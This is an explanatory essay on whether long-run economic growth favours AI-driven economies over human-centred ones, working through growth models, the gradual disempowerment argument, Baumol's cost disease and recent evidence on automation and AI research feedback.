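# Does long-run economic growth favour AI-driven economies over human-centred ones?

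## The question and the growth theory behind it

Long-run economic growth is the rise in what an economy can produce over decades, setting aside booms and recessions. In the industrial era, wages have risen along with it because growing economies needed workers. Some researchers now argue that this link could break. They expect economies that hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) to outgrow economies built around people, and human influence to shrink as a result. Their argument draws on growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises, and on history, since economic systems have displaced one another before.

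An AI-driven economic system is an economy, firm or state in which AI does most of the work. In stronger forms, AI also makes most of the decisions, or output mainly serves ends other than people's. In a human-centred economic system, people do much of the work, make the main decisions and are the ones who benefit from the output. These labels describe whole systems, whereas Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, divides a single economy into two parts. The "AI economy" is everything AI produces, and the "human economy" is everything else, including the energy and chips that AI uses up. This division is useful for measuring AI's output, but it doesn't specify who makes the decisions or who benefits.

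Much of the literature also assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. AGI alone doesn't cover physical work, so a model in which machines do everything also requires capable robots.

### Work, decisions and purposes

In a hypothetical bicycle factory owned by a pension fund, robots and software do every job in the building. The fund's trustees still appoint the managers, the managers still choose what to build, people ride the bicycles, and the profits pay retired teachers. Almost none of the factory's income goes to wages, but people still run it and it exists for their benefit.

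Now suppose the managers let an AI system pick the designs, the suppliers and the investments, because its choices earn more. AI now makes the decisions too, although the bicycles still go to people. The factory stops serving human purposes only when its output goes elsewhere, for example if it switches to making parts for data centres that run further AI operations no person asked for.

Decisions can also pass to AI before the work does. In a warehouse where software assigns each human picker the next task, the software makes some of the decisions while people still do the work. Evidence that AI is replacing workers therefore doesn't show who decides or who benefits. This distinction matters because growth theory is almost entirely about the work. Its equations include machines and workers, but usually not who makes the decisions.

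"Favour" is equally ambiguous. It could mean that AI-driven economies grow faster than human-centred ones, that they take customers, investment or territory from human-centred rivals, or that they reshape institutions so that laws, taxes and political rights come to suit AI-driven production.

One economy can grow faster than another without hurting anyone. Suppose two economies start at equal size, and one grows at 4% a year and the other at 2%. After fifty years, the slower one's share of their joint output has fallen from half to about 27%, but it is 2.7 times as large as when it started. A firm whose customers leave for a cheaper rival is much worse off, because it shrinks outright. Institutions can also change without any difference in growth. A government that comes to draw most of its revenue from a few AI companies may be able to neglect its voters, even if the economy grows at the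 same 2% as before.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation bit by bit, even without a sudden AI takeover or any AI system plotting against them. The version below combines two of the paper's six core claims and adds competitive pressure, which the paper describes separately, because the growth question depends on it.

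1. Economies and states today broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They deliver it partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thinking.
3. AI will offer a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, and firms and states that refuse it will lose out to those that accept it.
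4. As economies and states come to need people less, people lose much of their ability to steer them, and results drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system spreads to the others. Economic power buys favourable policy, for instance, and favourable policy yields more economic power.
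6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps cannot even secure their own subsistence.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. On the economic side, Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output and that payments for labour take around 60%. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay. The customer has money mainly from being able to do useful work. If that work disappeared and nothing else supplied an income, producers would have less reason to make the coffee.

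The paper makes a parallel argument about states. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need pushed them towards mass schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. The paper's example of what happens when the need weakens is rentier states, which live on oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens' work.

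The paper rightly notes that states' dependence on people is hard to notice because no state has ever existed without it. That also makes the claim hard to test. History offers only partial cases, in which a state needed its citizens less, so any conclusion about a state that doesn't need them at all is an extrapolation.

None of the paper's six claims mentions growth, which enters the argument through competition. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind, investors move their money to firms that can scale faster, and states that rely on people lose ground to states that do not. Economists call the business half of this market selection, the process by which firms or investors with more profitable behaviour gain share while others shrink. As a claim about long-run growth, the argument needs four conditions to hold: machines can replace labour, replacing it raises growth, faster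 growth brings dominance, and people lose power once nobody needs their work. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a firm can drive out its rivals with a single lasting cost advantage and never grow faster than average again. The fourth condition could hold even if growth never speeds up. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for both a mild outcome, in which people stay rich while their share of influence dwindles, and a severe one, in which they cannot meet basic needs.

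### Growth theory from the beginning

Economists describe an economy's output with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual one is

Y = A F(K, L)

Here Y is output and L is labour. K is capital, the produced inputs such as buildings, machines, chips and software that people accumulate by investing. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, which reflects technology and everything else that lets the same machines and workers produce more.

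A common version sets F(K, L) equal to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only the capital raises output by just 26%, because the same workers are spread over twice as many machines. Each extra machine adds less than the last, which is called diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns explain why investment alone cannot keep an economy of this kind growing. Suppose labour and productivity are fixed at 1, people save and invest a fifth of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With one unit of capital, output is 1, investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so the capital stock grows quickly. By the time it reaches 8 units, output is only 2 and investment and wear are both 0.4, so growth stops. If people then double their saving rate, output climbs to about 2.8 and stops again. More saving raises the level of output once but leaves the long-run growth rate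 at zero. Similarly, AI could make an economy 40% richer without making it grow faster for ever, and evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other.

Total factor productivity, A, keeps growth going. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, breaks down the growth of output per hour in US private business from 1948 to 2013, which averaged 2.5% a year. A more educated and experienced workforce accounts for 0.3 points of that, more capital relative to output for 0.1, and total factor productivity for 2.0. (The productivity figure includes the effect of any investment that productivity itself brought about.) Productivity, which an earlier economist called the "measure of our ignorance", is the largest component but the one economists measure least directly. They calculate it as whatever growth the measured inputs fail to explain.

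The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In the formula above, if markets are competitive, the labour share is always two thirds, the exponent on L. It is constant because of the formula's particular form. In general, the share depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

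Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using more machines per worker. If they raise the ratio of machines to workers by 5%, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5, and labour's share of income rises because relative wages have grown by more than the ratio has. If they raise the ratio by 20%, the elasticity is about 2 and labour's share falls. Economists call the two inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one, in which case the input that grows faster loses income share. When the elasticity is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes and the faster-growing input gains share. People can build machines much faster than they can raise more workers, so labour's share would tend to fall if the elasticity is above one and rise if it is below.

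It also decides how far machines alone can take an economy. A more flexible production function is

Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a sets the weight on capital, B measures how much technology multiplies each worker's effort, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). Take an elasticity of 0.5, so that ρ is −1, with a at one third and both K and BL at 1. Output is then 1. Now make the capital stock infinite. Output rises to 1.5 and no further, because labour has become a bottleneck, an input that limits the total however much there is of everything else. With an elasticity above one there is no such ceiling.

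### Two regularities of industrial growth

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified several patterns that held in industrial economies over long periods. The two relevant "Kaldor facts" are that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and that the labour share of income stays roughly constant.

US output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), and Jones puts the average growth rate at about 2% a year. The Great Depression cut output per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy had passed its old peak. Although growth slowed from 2.5% a year in 1950–1973 to 1.8% in 1973–1995, it never stayed far from 2% for long.

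Steady 2% growth dates back only about a century and a half. In Western Europe and the United States taken together, output per person only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820, and it grew by roughly 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820. Growth has already accelerated greatly once, so the 2% trend since then is a weak argument against another large acceleration.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, explains how the two regularities fit together. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is not above one, so the supply of labour limits output, and inventors profit most from technology that multiplies each worker's effective labour. Rich countries have raised that multiplier, B in the formula, by about 2% a year. If people save a constant fraction of output, capital and output grow at the same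 rate as effective labour, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stay constant.

Trammell and Korinek find that if AI makes capital a gross substitute for labour, both regularities would break down under almost any standard assumptions. Growth would speed up dramatically, since machines could build more machines without being limited by the supply of workers, and the labour share would fall towards zero. Whether AI will make capital a gross substitute is disputed, and they do not estimate how likely it is.

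The labour share has already been falling. In the data Jones uses, it averaged 65.8% from 1948 to 2000 and had fallen to 61.3% by 2012. The latest official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This preliminary figure covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of the US economy. The two sources measure the share differently, so subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the fall.

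The decline that Jones describes probably does not yet mark the arrival of an AI-driven economy. It began around 2000, long before today's AI systems, and he was unsure whether it was temporary or structural. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has risen by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. If machines were freely replacing workers, the labour share should be collapsing while growth soared, but so far the share in the United States has only drifted and growth has been ordinary.

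### Korinek's three ages

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), he places the possible change in a longer history by asking which input was scarce in each era.

| Age | Production function | What holds output back |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A F(T, L) | Land (T) |
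| Industrial | Y = A F(K, L) | Labour |
| AGI | Y = A F(K, L + M) | Neither labour nor capital |

In the Malthusian age, technology barely improved and land was fixed. Each additional worker on the same land added less output, so population grew until income fell to subsistence. Land was valuable and an extra worker was, in purely economic terms, dispensable. The Industrial Revolution reversed this. Technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries.

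In the third age, M stands for machines, including AI computing and robots. The plus sign means that a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, so an economy short of labour can build machines instead. People or machines can then produce both capital and labour in any quantity.

The scheme is useful for orientation, but it is not evidence that the third age will come. Korinek assumes the perfect substitution, and also that robots will follow soon after AGI. The scheme also simplifies the first age. Jones uses fixed land in his own models, but concedes that until recently people who ran short of land may simply have moved on and found more. Some scarcity would remain in the third age. Korinek writes that no fixed factor would hold output back, but in the same paper he lists land, energy and raw materials as things that machines cannot reproduce at will, and he expects at least land to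 gain value as everything else multiplies.

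## Growth when machines can replace labour

Trammell and Korinek, whose review appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, build their central result on the perfect substitution of Korinek's third age. They write output as

Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A now stands for what one machine produces in a year, and B for what one worker produces. Because output can take the form of new machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An economy with the industrial formula, K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), produces nothing without workers. When machines can replace labour, output would fall from AK + BL to AK if every worker stayed at home.

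### Machines that build machines

Suppose the owners of machines reinvest a share s of what the machines produce, workers spend all their wages, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. If there are K machines and each produces A a year, the stock grows by sAK − dK a year, which is a growth rate of sA − d. This rate doesn't depend on the number of machines, so a billion machines grow at the same rate as a thousand, without diminishing returns. Machines that can produce more machines with little or no human labour are called self-replicating capital.

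Suppose A = 0.5, owners save 40% of what their machines produce, and 5% of machines wear out each year. In one year, 100 machines produce output worth 50 machines. Their owners consume 30 machines' worth and add the other 20 to the stock, while five old machines wear out, leaving 115. The stock keeps growing by 15% a year. Suppose also that human output, BL, grows by 2% a year and starts at 60% of all income. The labour share, BL/(AK + BL), then falls towards zero because machine output, AK, grows faster than human output.

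| Year | Machine output | Human output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 162 | 73 | 31% |
| 22 | 866 | 93 | 10% |
| 40 | 10,715 | 132 | 1% |

Total output grows by about 7% in the first year and by almost 14% in year 22, although the machines have not improved. Human output also keeps rising, even as people's share of the total falls. How quickly the labour share falls depends on who saves. If workers also invest 40% of their income, machine output jumps by 45% in the first year, because wages are at first the larger source of money for new machines. The labour share then reaches 10% in about 13 years.

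In the AK economy, unlike the industrial one, a higher saving rate raises growth permanently. The economy above consumes 60% of its machine output. One that consumes only 20% grows by 35% a year and, from an equal start, has about five times as many machines after ten years. So this model does favour economies that spend less on people, at least for a while. But the frugal economy's total consumption overtakes the other's after about seven years, because its output is so much larger by then. Fast growth therefore requires somebody to postpone consumption, but the output can still serve people.

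Perfect substitution is an extreme case. With gross substitution, scarce labour no longer caps output, but growth can still stop. Take the flexible formula from the previous section with an elasticity of 2, a weight on capital of one third and effective labour fixed at 1. As machines accumulate, output per machine falls towards a floor of one ninth. If 20% of output is saved and 5% of capital wears out each year, the stock grows only while each machine produces more than a quarter of a unit a year. Growth therefore stops at 16 units of capital and an output of 4, compared with 2 in the industrial example. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by making exceptions for cases where saving is negligible or machines replicate very slowly.

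Better machines solve the problem. In this example, the floor rises above a quarter once machines are 2.25 times as productive, and growth then never stops. Any further improvement raises the growth rate. In the simple AK economy, doubling A from 0.5 to 1 raises growth from 15% a year to 35%. Inventors would also have good reason to focus on machines, since labour would no longer limit output.

### Land

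Robots cannot build more land. To see how much this matters, Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input:

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

W is the amount of land, A is again total factor productivity, and K is all machines, including those that do what workers used to do. Human labour still exists, but it is now too small a part of the total to affect the result. The exponent α is machine owners' share of income, and 1 − α is landowners' share.

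If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital and output end up growing at the same rate, g. Output growth is productivity growth plus α times capital growth, so

g = g_A + αg, which gives g = g_A / (1 − α)

Long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by 1 − α, the share of inputs that people cannot accumulate. In today's economy, those inputs are mostly people's own labour. Capital's share is about 33%, so productivity growth of 1% a year produces long-run growth of 1%/0.67, or about 1.5% a year. If machines take over all the work, only land remains fixed. With land's share at 5% and capital's at 95%, the same productivity growth produces long-run growth of 1%/0.05, or 20% a year.

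The difference comes from reinvestment. A 1% productivity gain raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more capital. Today that extra capital raises output by a further 0.33%, and each further round of reinvestment adds much less. With a capital share of 95%, the second round adds 0.95%, the third adds 0.90%, and all the rounds together raise output by 20%.

It would take a long time to get there. With the saving rate and machines of the earlier example, growth starts at about 15% and rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Land also means that saving more no longer raises growth permanently, because the saving rate doesn't appear in the formula for g, although it would still affect growth for decades.

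The 20% figure depends on a land share of 5%, which Trammell and Korinek's formula holds constant. They report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, that this share is not appreciably rising, and that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if land and machines are gross complements, land's share rises as machines multiply. At a share of 20%, productivity growth of 1% gives growth of 5%, and at 50% it gives 2%, which is ordinary industrial growth. Trammell and Korinek accept that resources may eventually slow growth in this way, but expect a substantial period of fast growth first.

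### Rising wages and expensive robots

None of this happens while robots cost too much to be worth building. Ordinary economic growth can gradually make them worthwhile, a point that Trammell and Korinek trace to the economist Robin Hanson. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models computers that start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. At this stage they mostly complement human work, and wages rise as computers improve. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall, and the growth rate may rise tenfold or more.

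Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does costs $1 million, and that each worker today uses equipment worth $125,000. Labour earns two thirds of income and capital one third, so a worker's wage is twice what their equipment earns, or as much as $250,000 of equipment would earn. An investor with $1 million therefore earns four times as much from ordinary equipment as from a robot that saves one wage. As the economy grows, equipment per worker and wages rise together, while the return on each dollar invested stays about the same. Once equipment per worker reaches $500,000, the wage equals the return on $1 million of equipment, so the robot is as good an investment. At growth of 2% a year this takes about 70 years, even if robots never get cheaper. If their price halves, it takes about 35 years.

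Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost. Their argument assumes that the price of these machines stays fixed while wages rise. If people have to assemble the machines, or if the machines need a scarce mineral, their price rises with wages, which delays the point when they become cheaper than workers. The argument also gives no reason to expect the change soon.

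### Fast growth with a steady labour share

Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which growth is rapid but the labour share doesn't vanish. For example, machines alone might build machines, so that their number still grows by 15% a year, while consumer goods such as restaurant meals need both machines and people. If the output of those goods is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), which is a Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity of substitution is exactly one.

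In an economy where factories can run without people but restaurants cannot, consumption grows 5% a year, a third of the rate of capital, if the number of workers stays constant. That is far above the industrial norm, yet workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods indefinitely.

The exception holds only if the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly one. If it is slightly higher, the labour share falls to zero. If it is slightly lower, people become a bottleneck and consumption grows only as fast as technology raises each worker's output. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside for this reason, though they say it resembles recent decades, in which manufacturing became more capital-intensive while services kept hiring.

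It still matters for the wider argument, because it shows that a growth explosion needs much less than full automation. Machines only have to be able to make machines. The first signs of an explosion would therefore appear in the supply chains of robots and computers, and the fact that waiters and nurses still have jobs would not rule one out.

### Whether capital has begun to replicate itself

Philip Trammell has helped to build a measure at Stanford University that traces a dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to find how much of it pays for capital and how much for labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators of an AI-driven transformation, and two of them use this measure, called the network-adjusted private capital share.

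Suppose a sensor costs $100. The maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its machines and buys parts for $40. The parts supplier splits its $40 equally between workers and the owners of its equipment. Capital's direct share is 30%, but its network-adjusted share is 50%, because it includes the $20 that goes to the owners of the supplier's equipment. If nobody in the chain earned a wage, the network-adjusted share would be 100%, and machines would be replicating themselves completely. A factory with no workers can still be far below 100%, since people may be mining its copper and driving its lorries.

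As of July 2026, the figure for electronics manufacturing was flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry was also flat, and below a peak earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek mention a separate analysis of the supply chains for robotics and computer equipment, which also showed little sign of a growth explosion.

The tracker's other indicators are more mixed. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity is ordinary. Real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, are rated as mild evidence of transformation. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets are rated as strong evidence, but both had been rising for years before recent AI. The researchers compare each indicator with its level around 2010, so an old trend that continues can earn the top rating. They see no decisive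 evidence overall, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab quotes Trammell as finding little sign of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

These measures could miss early signs of self-replication. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), which Trammell co-wrote, estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Nvidia designs AI chips that other firms manufacture, and the statistics miss most of the income it generates in the United States. The gap could reach two percentage points by 2028. The same omission may hide capital income in electronics, where self-replication should appear first. However, a firm that raises its prices and keeps the profit can increase the measured capital share without replacing any workers.

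An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth would not be explosive, but growth data that show no clear change cannot rule out the early stages of a transformation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, an effect that normal fluctuations could easily hide.

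### When automated research speeds up growth

Machines could also take over research while people still do most other work. Growth would then depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A standard model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is research effort, β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances, and λ is below one if researchers get in each other's way. The ratio λ/β gives the long-run response, which is how many per cent technology eventually gains from 1% more research effort.

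With human researchers the process ends there, because better technology doesn't produce more scientists, but it repeats when machines do the research. Technology that is 1% better raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines, which improve technology by another λ/β per cent. If λ/β is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes, whereas below one the rounds shrink towards zero.

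For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third. At that value, a single doubling of research effort eventually improves technology by about 41%, compared with 26% without the feedback. That gain is valuable but doesn't sustain growth by itself. Where growth depends on a rising population, automating research would raise the growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

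Artificial researchers might do better than human ones. The average ability of human researchers seems to have fallen as the profession grew, whereas a laboratory can run any number of copies of its best model. Allowing for this raises the estimated ratio to about three fifths. The ratio also appears to be higher than average in two fields that would supply more and better artificial researchers. It is around 5 for semiconductors, if chip research borrowed nothing from other industries, and above one for the efficiency of AI software.

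How high the ratio must be depends on how the rest of the economy works, as Trammell and Korinek's equations imply:

| How the economy makes its output | Ratio above which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| Labour is a bottleneck | 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas, with capital's share at one third | 0.67 |
| Machines and land, with land's share at 5% | 0.05 |
| Machines alone | 0 |

Once production no longer needs people, the threshold drops from well above the economy-wide ratio of one third to well below it. Automating both research and production therefore has a far greater effect on growth than automating research alone.

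Even a feedback loop that dies away could bring a few years of very rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The rapid progress might last just long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate everything else, which would make the acceleration permanent.

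Even a vast number of researchers might achieve little. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which leaves extra researchers idle. Much useful knowledge comes from running factories and hospitals, and accumulates only as fast as the real economy grows. Inventors also profit only until somebody invents something better, and if that happens within weeks, few investors will pay for the research. In some models that include this effect, automating part of research slows growth.

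### The research feedback in 2026

Such a feedback should appear first at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes early chatbots that helped with short pieces of code, followed by agents that write and edit whole files. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the software developer Willison (2026) describes. But spending is an input, and the feedback depends on how much it speeds up research.

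Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether progress in AI can now sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would speed up even without additional human researchers or computing power. Their calculation has three steps.

1. Extra research makes AI software more efficient, so that the same ability takes less computing power. Both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research gives 1% more efficiency.
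2. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, an efficiency gain of about 15% is worth one point.
3. More capable AI speeds up research. If one extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%, that research produces the efficiency needed for another point, and the acceleration sustains itself.

To judge the third step, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI sped engineers up. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the 15% a point that would have made them more than nine times as productive. The engineers probably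 also overestimated their gain. If it was really twofold, the increase was only about 4% a point.

The best available guess is that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but that guess is fragile. An average over 16 points does not show recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The threshold could instead be too low. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing that much faster, each unit of research may be achieving less than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

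In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think each extra point probably has an increasing effect on research.

The pace of AI progress doesn't show how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. In that model, progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, for instance because companies are investing heavily, and the number can pass one before anyone notices progress speeding up.

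Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code that a computer can check automatically, from the broad abilities that most work requires. They think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate only in the narrow abilities. The acceleration could also stall because there is too little data or computing power for experiments, or because the economy grows too slowly to pay for larger investments. So far AI's effects on the wider economy are small. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

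## Bottlenecks that keep human work essential

Economists who doubt that AI will cause a growth explosion often accept that it will take over much of the work. They argue that some tasks essential to production will still need people. However good machines get at everything else, those tasks would limit total output, and the people who can do them would receive much of the income. If they are right, an economy could automate most of its work and still grow slowly.

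### Baumol's cost disease

The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who divided the economy into two sectors in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). In one, which includes most manufacturing, output per worker rises steadily. In the other it hardly rises, because the customer is buying the worker's time itself. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, always takes two and a half hours of labour, half an hour from each of five musicians. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or people would choose other jobs, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

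It also slows growth. Take 100 workers, each of whom can produce one unit of goods or one unit of services a year, and customers who always want equal amounts of the two. At first, 50 people work in each sector, producing 50 units of goods and 50 of services. When goods workers become ten times as productive, only about nine are needed, the other 91 work in services, and output of both rises to 91, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement leaves one worker in goods and raises output of both to 99, a gain of 9%. No amount of progress in goods can raise output of both above 100. Baumol concluded that if such an economy keeps its two outputs in proportion, its growth rate falls towards zero.

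Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), dividing the economy into tasks instead of sectors. Either a machine or a person can do a given task, but output requires all the tasks, which are gross complements. Machines gain income share when they take over another task, but lose it when they become more plentiful in the tasks they already do. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, these two effects can cancel out, so that growth and the labour share both hold steady while people do fewer and fewer of the tasks.

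With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year gives long-run growth of 2%. Half of that growth comes from concentrating the same number of workers on 1% fewer tasks, and the other half comes from the automated tasks no longer being scarce. Automation may therefore have produced a century and a half of 2% growth, so that record is not evidence that automation has been weak. Aghion and his co-authors also allowed that growth could explode if AI automates every task in both production and research.

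### What free tasks are worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if some tasks suddenly cost nothing. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making half of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by 1/0.5. This doubles output once, and growth after that depends on the other half. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%.

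| Share of the economy made free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The gains are small only if the elasticity is well below one. At an elasticity of one or more, a single free task would make output infinite.

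The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the free tasks contribute nothing more. If they move to the remaining work and are equally good at it, the gain still comes only once but is much larger. If labour were the only other input and the elasticity were 0.5, free machines for half the tasks would let twice as many people do each remaining task, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work could rise from just under 20% to almost 80%. That is an upper limit, since few accountants can become electricians, and those who did would need tools and vans.

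### Growing faster without earning more

An input can grow much faster than the rest of the economy while its share of income shrinks. Suppose two inputs each earn half of all income, and one grows a hundredfold while the other stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the growing input's income falls to a hundredth of the other's, or about 1% of the total, and output almost doubles. If the elasticity is 2, the growing input earns ten times as much as the other, or about 91% of the total, and output rises thirtyfold.

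American farming resembles the first case. In Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity grew by 3.3% a year in agriculture from 1950 to 2021, against about 1.2% in private business as a whole. Growth of 3.3% a year means that the same labour, land and machinery produced about ten times as much in 2021 as in 1950. Yet in the national accounts, agriculture has shrunk from roughly 7% of US output to about 1%. The elasticity explains only part of this decline, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

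Computing is a cleaner example because people still want computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Computing power has multiplied, but its price has fallen even faster. The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. These data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

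AI could follow the same path. If its output is a gross complement to human work, AI could do more and more of the economy's calculations while AI companies earn a falling share of income. Taking over new tasks could prevent this, but getting better at the tasks AI already does would not. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose from 35% to 42%. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread to new tasks outweighs the cost disease even when tasks are gross complements, and capital's share grows.

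When machines take over some of a job's tasks, the tasks left to people can become more valuable. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of what they do. Automation is more likely to lower pay for drivers, whose job is mostly one task.

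### Seventy years of automation, measured

How tightly these bottlenecks bind depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti tried to measure. Their paper has changed considerably between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar they gave in February 2026, attributed about half of past growth to automation and put the gap between machine and human improvement at 5 percentage points a year. The figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which has a warning on its title page that the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti released a later version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

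They start from official data on output, labour and capital for US private business since 1950, and for five industries. These data don't include how many tasks machines did in each decade. To estimate this, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, firms have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

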